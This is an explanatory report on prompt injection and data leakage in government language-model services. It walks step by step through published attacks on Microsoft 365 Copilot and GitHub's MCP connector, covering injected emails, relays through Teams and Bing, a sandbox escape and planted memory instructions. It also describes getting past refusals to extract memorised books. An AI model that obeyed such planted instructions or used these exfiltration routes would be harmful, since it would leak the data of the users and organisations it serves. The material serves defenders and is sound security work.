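# Security of language-model components in government services: prompt injection, data leakage and vulnerability advisories

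## What is a language-model component, and why can it not separate instructions from data?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a given text continues. Government services use such models to answer questions from the public, search case files and draft letters. In these services, ordinary software gathers the text, sends it to the model and acts on the reply by showing it on a screen, saving it to a record or running a command. The language-model component of a service is the part that sends text to a model and uses the reply, together with its prompts, data sources, tools and supporting software.

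A language-model component creates two security problems. Prompt injection is text that the application treats as content but that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Data leakage is the disclosure of confidential data through a model, its outputs, its logs or its provider, whether or not an attacker is involved.

### One request, step by step

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the UK government's app for public services. A typical question is how to apply for a UTR, a taxpayer's reference number, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. The application first checks the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. It then searches an index of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into some 700,000 passages, for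 the passages closest in meaning to the question. Searching a document store and passing the results to the model with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The model receives the passages and the question along with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is sent with every request. GOV.UK Chat's system prompt instructs the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK style, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

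GOV.UK Chat answers questions but takes no actions. An agent is a model that can also call tools, such as search, email or a database, and act on the results. Each request sent to the model is longer than the last as it works. *OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025), the documentation for the gpt-oss models, gives a small worked example. The operator's instructions list a weather tool, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model produces a line of text that names the tool and the city, then stops. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model, which continues from there. In a public service, the added result might be an email, a case file or a web page.

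All these pieces reach the model as one sequence. Developers usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that, before the model runs, software turns this list into a single string of tokens (words or fragments of words), with special tokens marking where each message begins. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. Software then adds that token to the sequence and repeats the computation.

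The roles are therefore a convention the model learned in training. Hugging Face shows two chat models, built from the same base model, that use quite different markers. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. OpenAI's models also learn an order of priority for conflicting instructions, with the operator's text above the user's and tool results at the bottom, but this ranking is learned behaviour too. Similarly, OpenAI's documentation says that describing a required output format in the prompt influences the model but doesn't guarantee the format. To guarantee it, the developer has to enforce the format in the software that selects the tokens.

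### The layers of a component, and where the model comes from

The bottom layer of a component is the model, a very large file of learned numbers. Serving software loads the model, converts messages into tokens and runs the predictions. Connecting libraries assemble prompts and link the model to search indexes and tools. The application is the top layer, with its screens, user permissions and stored records.

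In October 2025 GOV.UK Chat used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform. A Ruby on Rails application controlled the search and the prompts and kept questions and answers for 12 months. The first prototype, in July 2023, used LangChain, an open-source library for building language-model applications, which the team later dropped. Even this fairly simple service calls models several times for each question. A second model computes the embeddings for the search, and further calls to a language model classify the question and check the draft answer. Each layer can have its own flaws, and often a different organisation has to fix them.

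How much of this a team controls depends on how it obtains the model. The UK Government describes the main routes in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), which sets out its rules for departments, and in its *AI Insights* guide to generative AI (updated in December 2025).

| Route | What the team controls | What follows for security |
|---|---|---|
| Public app, such as ChatGPT in a browser | Only what staff type | Staff must not enter official information unless it is already public or has clearance for publication |
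| Feature inside a bought product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot | Settings and access rights | The feature may reach any data that its user can reach |
| Provider's interface (API), called from the team's own software | The application, including filters and logs on every request and reply | The text still goes to the provider, under the provider's retention terms |
| Managed cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock | The application and the cloud account around the model | The team can get a private instance, but the platform does not vouch for other companies' models |
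| Self-hosting, in a private cloud or on one machine | Everything, including the model file | Data stays in the team's own environment, and the team must secure and update the model |

The hosting arrangements in the table differ in who sees the data and who does the repairs, but in all of them the model receives instructions and content in one sequence.

### Injection and jailbreaking

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's authority on cyber security. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, described a recruitment system in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The system asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a post, and places each candidate's CV after that request. One candidate has hidden text in the CV that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate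 for interview. If the model does so, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

This is indirect injection. The attacker never uses the scoring tool, but places an instruction in a document, email or web page that the model processes for someone else. The instruction makes the model act against the interests of its own user or operator. In direct injection, the user types the instruction into the system, as when a member of the public gets a benefits chatbot to break its rules. Usually only that user sees the result.

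Government departments are exposed to indirect prompt injection because part of their job is to receive documents from strangers. Anyone who can send a letter or file a form can put text into a prompt. The UK Government's *AI Insights* guide to prompt risks (updated in March 2026) warns that internal systems are exposed as well as public chatbots, and that the injected instruction may be in an image attached to an email.

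An injected instruction is a successful attack only if it affects what the model does. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, points out that a model may ignore an instruction in a document, and that an alarm triggered by suspicious wording does not show whether the wording took effect.

Jailbreaking is a related attack that tries to get round the safety rules a model's maker has given it, such as a rule against helping to build weapons. It often uses role-play or an elaborate fictional setting, and it needs no application or third-party document. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people confuse the two. He reserves "injection" for attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, a definition that maxime.sh's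 *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints.

The difference matters in practice because a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still carry out an injected instruction to approve a candidate or forward a file. Both are normal office work and break none of the model maker's safety rules. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat uses "jailbreaking" more loosely, for any output outside the chatbot's intended use. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of attacks, file jailbreaking under prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* points out. A buyer who sees either term on a product or test result needs to ask which attack the supplier meant.

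### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites that use databases. SQL is the language in which software sends commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and can sometimes copy or alter the entire database. In his August 2025 talk *The Lethal Trifecta*, Willison traces both attacks to the habit of joining trusted instructions and untrusted input as strings of text.

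David C accepts the family resemblance but thinks the comparison dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same cure. SQL injection has a complete one, the parameterised query:

```
Command:  SELECT status FROM applications WHERE surname = ?
Value:    (whatever the applicant typed)
```

The database engine receives the command and the value separately. It interprets the command before it fills in the question mark, and then only compares the value with surnames. If an applicant types SQL into the form, the engine searches for that text as a surname instead of running it.

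Compare a prompt for answering letters from the public, simplified here from the template in Defra's *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a guide for developers at the UK's environment department:

```
Draft a reply to the letter in DOCUMENT.
Use only the facts in CONTEXT.

[DOCUMENT]
(whatever the member of the public wrote)
[/DOCUMENT]

[CONTEXT]
(whatever the search returned)
[/CONTEXT]
```

The layout looks much like the query, with a fixed part and slots for the rest. But software fills the slots before anything reaches the model, which computes its next token from the entire text. The bracketed markers are also text, so a letter-writer can type them too. Software can strip out such forgeries, but the model still has no equivalent of the query's question mark, a place whose contents it can only treat as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*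 (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

Role labels have less effect inside a model than their designers intended, and text that sounds like a user's request can register as one even when it is labelled as something else. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the classifier still identified the messages as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88%, and the probability for "tool" never passed 20%.

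Attacks were also more likely to work when the model more strongly misread the planted command as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate rose from 2% where this misreading was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The four models in the relabelling test had 20 to 120 billion parameters (learned numbers), so it is unclear how far the finding extends to the largest commercial models.

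Models often do ignore instructions placed in data. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. The UK Government's playbook states that a model cannot distinguish user input from system instructions, which is too strong as a description of behaviour. But models have no mechanism that guarantees the separation every time, and an attacker can keep rewording a command until one attempt succeeds.

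Could better training supply the guarantee? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot, for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representation. Suppose a perfect judge sees only that representation and must decide where a piece of text came from, with both origins equally likely. The judge's lowest possible error rate is

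error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical patterns to 1 when their patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the judge is wrong in 5% of cases. The second half of the argument is that training covers a finite number of phrasings, while an attacker can reword, translate or encode an instruction in endless ways, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot certify good behaviour on the rest.

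The proof is more limited than its conclusion suggests. It assumes that the patterns overlap in the deeper layers of a model, and the lack of a guarantee does not mean that any given attack will work. In the trio's trial, two small models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques. The theorem also does not apply to designs that process the two kinds of text separately, or that leave permission to use a tool to software outside the model. Whether a general-purpose model can be built with a true separation is not settled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) presents this as a research problem, with the proviso "if attainable". David C says only that there is a good chance prompt injection will never have a remedy as complete as the parameterised query.

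### The confused deputy

If injection is not a bug with a known repair, developers need another way to think about it. David C proposes the confused deputy, an older idea from computer security. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Suppose a shared program may write to a billing file that ordinary users may not change. If a user asks the program to save some output and gives the billing file as the destination, the program overwrites the bills because it has permission to write there.

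Programmers can repair a deputy of this kind by making the program check whether the user who made the request has permission to write to the file. This works only if the program can identify with certainty whose request it is handling. A language model cannot do this, because it receives the request and the material to be processed in the same sequence and infers from the wording which is which. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable", and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to look for another use case if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

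On this view, the damage depends mostly on the powers that the surrounding software gives the model. The October 2025 version of GOV.UK Chat drew on published guidance and could not take actions for anyone, so a successful injection would mainly produce a bad answer. An assistant that reads incoming email and can also search case files and send messages has far more powers that can be misused, and anyone who emails the department can try to instruct it.

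## How does an injected instruction lead to stolen data?

An injected instruction can spoil an answer in any language-model component, but an attacker needs more than that to steal data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make theft possible: the system has access to private data, it processes untrusted content (text or images that an attacker can influence), and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

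A benefits office might use an assistant that reads incoming letters, searches case files and emails replies. This assistant meets all three conditions, so a letter could instruct it to find another claimant's file and send it to the letter-writer. If the office limits the assistant to the letter in hand and published guidance, the assistant may still follow the instruction, but it has no other claimant's file to send. If the office instead keeps the case files available but gives the assistant only text written by its own staff, an outsider cannot insert an instruction. And if the assistant cannot send messages, open web addresses or write anywhere an outsider can see, it may still retrieve the other claimant's file and show it to a caseworker, but the attacker never receives it.

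Removing a condition for data theft prevents the theft but not other harms. The recruitment tool that David C described could still recommend the wrong candidate even if it had no way to send data out.

It is often hard to be sure that a condition is absent, especially the third, an exfiltration channel. This is any route by which data can leave the service for a place an attacker controls. A tool that sends email is an obvious example, and a web address is a less obvious one. When a browser requests a page or an image, it sends the address, including any extra text on the end, to the server named in it, and servers routinely log what they receive. If an injected instruction makes a model write an image address on the attacker's server with a claimant's name at the end, the name reaches the attacker as soon as anything tries to load the image, even if the image doesn't exist. A link works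 in the same way, but someone has to click it, whereas browsers load images automatically. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless, since any tool that can make a web request can pass data out.

Users can also create the combination themselves without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files while another fetches web pages. Each supplier can secure its own tool but can't control which other tools the user combines it with.

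### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and passes what it finds to a language model. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so the product meets the first two conditions by design. Its protection against theft therefore depended on detecting injections and blocking the routes by which data could leave.

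In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated an attack called EchoLeak that got past both defences. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The attacker also needed no account with the victim's organisation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first real-world exploit of this kind in a production system, and *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes each step.

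The first safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs trained to recognise injections and stop them before they reach the model. Microsoft calls indirect injection "cross-prompt injection". The researchers got an email past the classifiers by writing the instructions as if for the person receiving it, with no mention of AI, assistants or Copilot. Much ordinary office mail also tells the recipient to do things. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, so developers have little data for training classifiers.

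The email had no effect until Copilot's search selected it. If Copilot searched by meaning, as GOV.UK Chat does, a short email would match few questions. The researchers therefore wrote one long email, assuming the system would split it into passages. Each part opened with a common office subject, such as leave or staff induction, and repeated the instructions, so a question on any of those subjects could retrieve one of the passages. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". The team did not know how Copilot's search worked, and Ravia reports no retrieval rate, only that the email came up for questions on various topics. There was no safeguard to defeat at this step. The search treated a stranger's email as a possible source for an answer about internal policy and passed it to the model together with internal documents.

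Next, the model followed the instructions, which asked for the most sensitive information in its context. That could include the earlier conversation, any files and messages the search had found, and details loaded in advance, such as names. Copilot's access controls did not prevent this because they check whether the employee may see a document, and the employee was entitled to see all of this material. Ravia calls this step a "scope violation", a case of the confused deputy problem in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it without the user's consent.

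To get the data out, the instructions told the model to put it into a web address. Microsoft had anticipated this, so Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user could click them. But the answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a link's address can come straight after its wording or stand elsewhere in the text, with a label connecting the two. The filter recognised only the first form, so the researchers could use the second to steal data with one click from the user.

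The researchers removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image, which Markdown also allows in the labelled form. The browser refused to contact the attacker's server because of the page's content security policy, which is sent with the page and lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The list did include many of Microsoft's own services, so the researchers searched these for one that would forward a request, and found two. A SharePoint address worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams address required no action by the victim. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy permitted, and a Teams server then fetched the attacker's address with the stolen data in it, which the policy could not prevent because it restricts only the browser.

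Copilot normally cites the sources for an answer, which might have revealed the email. To prevent this, the email also included an instruction to its supposed recipient never to refer to the message.

Ravia says the team knows of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim Security sold a product for detecting such attacks, so it had an incentive to overstate the danger. But the technical account is specific enough to judge on its own, and Microsoft fixed the flaw.

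### New ways in: SearchLeak and CoSnitch

The next attack on the office version used a link instead of an email. *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack through the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. A link to the page can include a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt and ran when the page opened. One click on a crafted link was enough to start a search of the victim's mailbox, calendar and files. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that check for suspicious addresses were unlikely to block it.

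This kind of injection falls between direct and indirect, because the attacker wrote the text but it reached the model as the employee's own request. Labelling emails and documents as untrusted would not help, since the instruction is in neither. Varonis' *Reprompt* had earlier described a one-click attack of the same type on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which Microsoft patched in January 2026, according to The Next Web. The researchers were surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise product, which is supposed to have extra guardrails.

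SearchLeak also showed that a safeguard can act too late. Because a model's answer might contain HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, Microsoft had software mark the answer as plain text so that the browser would not act on any code in it. The software did this once the answer was complete, but Copilot's page shows an answer while the model is still producing it. As soon as an image tag appeared, the browser requested the image, sending the data out before the protection took effect. The request went to Bing, which the page's content security policy allowed. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches images from whatever address it receives, so Bing relayed the data, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

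In the demonstration, the attacker stole the subject line of an email, which can sometimes contain a one-time code that protects another account. Varonis points out that the attack needed the injected prompt, the delay in the protection and the open relay. The last two are types of web flaw that developers have known about for years, but without the injection the attacker could not have got an image tag into the answer.

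In August 2026, Varonis published *CoSnitch*, which describes another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal. The researchers found it mainly by talking to Copilot. Whenever Copilot declined a request, it explained why, and they used these explanations to work out how the safeguards operated, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. They eventually learned how to build a link that ran a prompt automatically.

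CoSnitch widened two of Willison's conditions. First, the attack could reach more data if the user had connected services such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar to Copilot Personal. Without those connections, it could reach only what the victim had told Copilot in conversation. Second, the attack could use Copilot's memory, which keeps facts about the user between conversations. If the user asked for a summary of a malicious web page, the page could plant instructions in that memory. The instructions would survive changing the password, closing all open sessions and re-enrolling the device, which are standard steps after an account break-in. One exposure to untrusted content could therefore affect every later conversation, including those in which the user showed Copilot nothing from outside.

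Copilot Personal is a consumer product, so CoSnitch matters to a government office mainly if staff use personal accounts for work. The mechanism could matter more widely, because any assistant with a lasting memory needs some rule for what may be written to that memory.

### ReLeak and its three exits

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*. The work came from the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did. An email arrives, an employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it. The attacks differ from EchoLeak in how they get the data out. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt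 injection stopped none of them.

One attack used images, with Bing as the relay. It was similar to SearchLeak, but the victim no longer had to click anything. Cato reported its three findings to Microsoft between late July and late August 2026, weeks after SearchLeak and Microsoft's repair were published. The repair had therefore stopped the published attack but left a similar path through the same service open.

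In another attack, injected instructions made Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, which sent the data to the outside address. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that in tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A safeguard that inspects what appears on the user's screen could not have caught this, because the attack did not need to display anything.

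The remaining attack, the most direct, used Copilot's ability to write and run short Python programs, such as ones that analyse a spreadsheet. Copilot runs them in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Antipov notes that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. The researchers broke the isolation and had a program send the data straight to an external server. Agents that organisations build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code-running feature, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to them.

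In August 2026 the security firm Rubrik had already demonstrated an escape from the sandbox, using a malicious document in an attack called ChatMate. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how an unseen attacker gains a live connection to the conversation when the user asks Copilot about the document. The attacker can then send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next, whereas the sender of an EchoLeak email had to decide in advance what to request, without knowing what the mailbox held.

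All these attacks were researchers' demonstrations, and there is no known case of anyone using them to steal data. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. The Hacker News (2026) describes SearchLeak as a proof of concept, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no reports of active exploitation. Varonis found no sign that anyone had abused CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no ReLeak victims when it published. Microsoft has since fixed all four vulnerabilities on its own servers.

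This is reassuring only up to a point, because a customer has limited means of checking it. In the attack that used generated files, the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's servers, so a department's own network logs would not have recorded it. In EchoLeak, the department would have seen a browser contacting Teams, which is routine in an office. Microsoft is much better placed than its customers to know whether anyone exploited such a flaw before it was fixed.

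### The same pattern at GitHub

This type of theft is not limited to Microsoft products, although Copilot's popularity in offices makes it an attractive subject for researchers. Willison lists 17 reports of it between April 2023 and June 2025, involving products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Slack and others. One concerns GitHub, where software developers store and share code.

GitHub offers an official MCP server, a connector that lets an agent work with a developer's projects. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project, so an agent that reads issues is reading text from strangers. The connector also gave the agent access to the developer's private projects and let it open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that anyone can read on a public project. An attacker could file an issue instructing the agent to put private material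 in a public pull request, wait for the developer's agent to process the issue, and then read the material there.

This attack is much simpler than EchoLeak. The attacker doesn't have to get around a link filter or use a relay, because pull requests are designed to publish text. A single connector supplied all three conditions, and each of its functions worked as designed, so it is harder to call any one of them the bug. A public body that develops some of its software in the open and keeps the rest private has this same mix of projects.

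### What an added capability changes

Suppliers fixed almost all the flaws on Willison's list promptly, usually by closing the route through which data had left. This is a sensible emergency repair, because an attacker gets nothing without a route out. But the model is still as likely as before to follow instructions in an email, so an attacker who finds another route out can inject instructions the same way. Copilot's record from EchoLeak to ReLeak fits this pattern well. Cato, quoted by Faisal, concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year between the two.

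Copilot also acquired new functions during that time, and several of them became part of an attack. The GitHub case adds one more.

| Capability | What it gave the attacker | Demonstrated in |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the mailbox to answer questions | A way in for anyone who can send an email | EchoLeak, ReLeak |
| Opening with a prompt already filled in from a link | A way in that looks like the user's own request | SearchLeak, CoSnitch |
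| Connecting to outside mail, files and calendars | More private data within reach | CoSnitch |
| Remembering facts between conversations | Instructions that persist after the first contact | CoSnitch |
| Showing images in answers | A way out that needs no click | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak |
| Creating documents | A way out after the conversation has ended | ReLeak |
| Running code | A direct way out, once the isolation fails | ReLeak |
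| Opening pull requests | A way out that is part of the tool's normal work | GitHub's MCP server |

The growing number of published attacks on Copilot partly reflects how hard people looked for them, so it does not prove that Copilot became easier to attack. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that drew up test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. As this kind of search gets cheaper, researchers and attackers will probably find more flaws, even in products that have not changed.

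A capability that is harmless in one assistant can complete the three conditions for data theft in another. In October 2025, GOV.UK Chat searched only published government pages. If it could also create PDF files, an outsider would still have no obvious place to plant an instruction, and the index would contain nothing secret. In an assistant that reads correspondence from the public and searches case files, the same ability might give an attacker the missing condition. A team therefore cannot rely on a feature's approval in one service when adding it to another.

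To find all the ways data can leave, a team also has to follow each of the model's outputs to wherever it goes next, and check whether any software along the way will open an address it finds there. A list of the tools the model can call would miss some of these routes. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the model only wrote text, and the browser and then a Microsoft server made the requests. In the generated-file attack, the model saved a document to the employee's own storage, which doesn't look like external communication, and a background process completed the theft.

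## How does a deployed model leak data when nobody has injected anything?

EchoLeak and its successors needed an injected instruction or a crafted link, but a language-model component can also disclose confidential data while doing what its operator and users asked. The data may come from the model's training, an office file that too many people can open, or a provider's logs. Staff may also paste it into a public chatbot.

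### Text memorised in training

During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers so that it predicts the training text better. Some passages, particularly ones that occur many times, affect those numbers so strongly that the model can later reproduce the passages word for word. This is called memorisation, and prompting the model to reproduce such a passage is called extraction. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training text, and counts a success if the model continues with exactly the other 50.

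In 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) showed that some models anyone can download had memorised long parts of copyrighted books. Commercial models have more protection because their makers train them to refuse such requests and may also filter inputs and outputs.

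Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether that protection works. In August and September 2025 they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the continuation. If a model refused, they sent the request again with random changes, such as altered capitals or lookalike characters, up to 10,000 times. They moved on once a reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the true continuation. They then kept asking for more, and finally measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. The best runs on the first Harry Potter novel went as follows:

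| Model | Altered requests needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run with the settings that worked best for that model, so the table should not be read as ranking the models by risk. The experiments covered eleven copyrighted books, and most recovered 10% or less. The team reported the procedure to the providers in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems in December. All four models are now well behind the newest ones, so the results do not show how much a current model would reproduce.

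A bestseller is an easy target because the web holds many copies and quotations of it and the attacker knows how it begins. A letter to a benefits office meets neither condition unless it has reached the web. But Cooper and colleagues point out that text can enter training data through other pages that quote it, so a department that published a file by mistake and then took it down can't assume no model has learned it. The risk is more direct when a department trains a model on its own files.

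### Why fine-tuning loses file permissions

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on an organisation's own examples. Suppose a benefits department fine-tunes a model on all its case files. Every caseworker may open ordinary claims, but only a small team may open fraud investigations. The training software uses the text of each file but not its access list. Every file changes the same set of numbers in the model, which has no record of which file contributed what.

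Every caseworker uses that one set of numbers. If one of them asks about a claimant under investigation, the model may produce a detail from the fraud file, and software can't prevent this by checking file permissions because the model doesn't open the file to answer. The department can train the model to refuse such questions, but refusal is learned behaviour, and Ahmed and colleagues got past it on two models just by retrying. The department can also erase a file from its records, but to reliably remove the file's influence on the model, it has to retrain the model without that file.

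A separate model for each access group would preserve the permissions only if the groups were few and stable, but staff change teams and sensitive cases often have their own access lists.

Permission-checked retrieval avoids the problem by keeping the files outside the model. The application passes the caseworker's identity to the search, which discards any passage the caseworker may not open before the software builds the prompt. The model cannot repeat a restricted fraud file because it never receives it. If the department changes someone's access, the next search can apply the change. A team can still fine-tune a model for tone or layout on examples that every user may see.

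The search software has to check whether the user is allowed to see each file. Some designs run the search under a service account that can read everything, then tell the model to withhold what the user should not see. That puts the fraud file in the prompt and relies on the model to follow the instruction. A search index can also hold an old copy of the access lists, so a caseworker who left the fraud team last month still gets its files.

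Some teams will still need to train on sensitive records, for example to sort incoming letters. NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written for public bodies by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends restricting access to such a model, limiting how many queries a user can send and how much detail the outputs give, and logging unusual queries. It also recommends differential privacy, a method of training that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. For every possible outcome of training, the method guarantees that

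P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

Here ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, at ε = 1 one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8 the limit rises to nearly 3,000 times, so a supplier's claim to use differential privacy means little unless it gives the value of ε. The training software usually achieves the guarantee by capping how much each training example can affect each adjustment to the model, and then adding random noise.

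The noise that differential privacy adds during training tends to make the model less accurate, especially when there are few training examples. The basic guarantee covers one record at a time, so a fact that appears in 50 letters about the same family gets much weaker protection unless the team treats all 50 as a single record. Differential privacy in training does not protect files that a search puts into the prompt.

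### Files that were always too widely shared

Retrieval that checks permissions can still leak data if those permissions are too broad. For example, a personnel officer might save a spreadsheet of disciplinary cases on an internal site that the whole department can open. It goes unnoticed for years because nobody knows where to look. Then the department turns on an assistant that searches by meaning, and a colleague asks whether anyone on the team has had a formal warning. The assistant finds the spreadsheet and answers. The software has worked correctly, because the colleague already had permission to open the file.

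A deployed model can leak data through oversharing. NCSC-IE warns that overly permissive access and uncontrolled sharing of documents make an AI system more likely to show sensitive data to the wrong people. The remedy is to correct the access rights, preferably before the assistant goes live. A team can start with the sites and links that are open to everyone, check them for personnel, legal and case material, and give each site an owner who must confirm who needs access. Removing a site from the assistant's index is quicker, but the files stay open to anyone who finds them another way.

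It also helps to log in as an ordinary new employee and ask the assistant about salaries, complaints and named colleagues. This kind of leak is hard to notice afterwards, since the logs show only an employee asking a question and getting an answer. Few of the Irish public bodies in NCSC-IE's survey had any monitoring specific to AI.

### The system prompt

A model can repeat any text it receives, including its system prompt. A Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions with one crafted prompt, and NCSC-IE includes the case in its assessment. A model may also paraphrase its instructions without being tricked, when it explains why it can't help. Copilot's explanations helped the CoSnitch researchers in a similar way.

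Operators commonly instruct the model never to disclose its system prompt. This reduces casual disclosure, but the model may fail to follow the instruction. NCSC-IE recommends access controls and monitoring to keep system prompts confidential, which is sensible for the stored copy. For a chatbot that anyone can use, it is safer to write the prompt on the assumption that it will become public.

The prompt should therefore contain no passwords, access keys, personal data or internal network addresses. The surrounding software can hold the database key and query the database, so the key never needs to be in the prompt. The prompt should also leave out rules that only work if claimants don't know them. If it includes an instruction to refer claims above a certain amount for a fraud check, a claimant who obtains the prompt knows what amount to stay under. Ordinary code can compare the amount with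 the limit after the model has processed the form. Leaking the remaining text would then be little more than embarrassing, although it could still help someone plan an injection by showing which tools the model has.

### What the provider keeps

Unless a department hosts the model itself, it sends its prompts to another company, along with any case files the search has added. That company may keep copies to investigate abuse, diagnose faults or show users their past conversations. Those copies can leak even if the model works correctly. In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews found exposed online storage belonging to 302.ai, a service that offers many companies' AI models in one place. The storage held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats*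 (2026). Nobody has confirmed that anyone accessed the files maliciously.

A service like this sits between the customer and the company that made the model. The model maker's terms, however good, don't bind an intermediary that keeps its own logs.

A provider can promise never to train on a customer's text and still store it for months. If the provider does train on the text, the model may memorise it and deleting it becomes difficult, for the same reasons as with fine-tuning. Terms often differ between a company's consumer app and its business service, and they change, so a department needs to check the contract for the exact product it uses.

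| Point to settle in the contract | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How long the provider keeps prompts, replies and uploaded files | Each may have its own period, and a court can order a provider to keep records longer |
| Whether the provider trains on any of the text | User ratings may fall under different terms, and a rating can carry the whole conversation with it |
| Who can read stored conversations | Employees or contractors may review them when a filter reports possible abuse |
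| Which other companies receive the text | Each one may hold a further copy |
| What the provider erases on request | Backups and caches may outlast the visible conversation |

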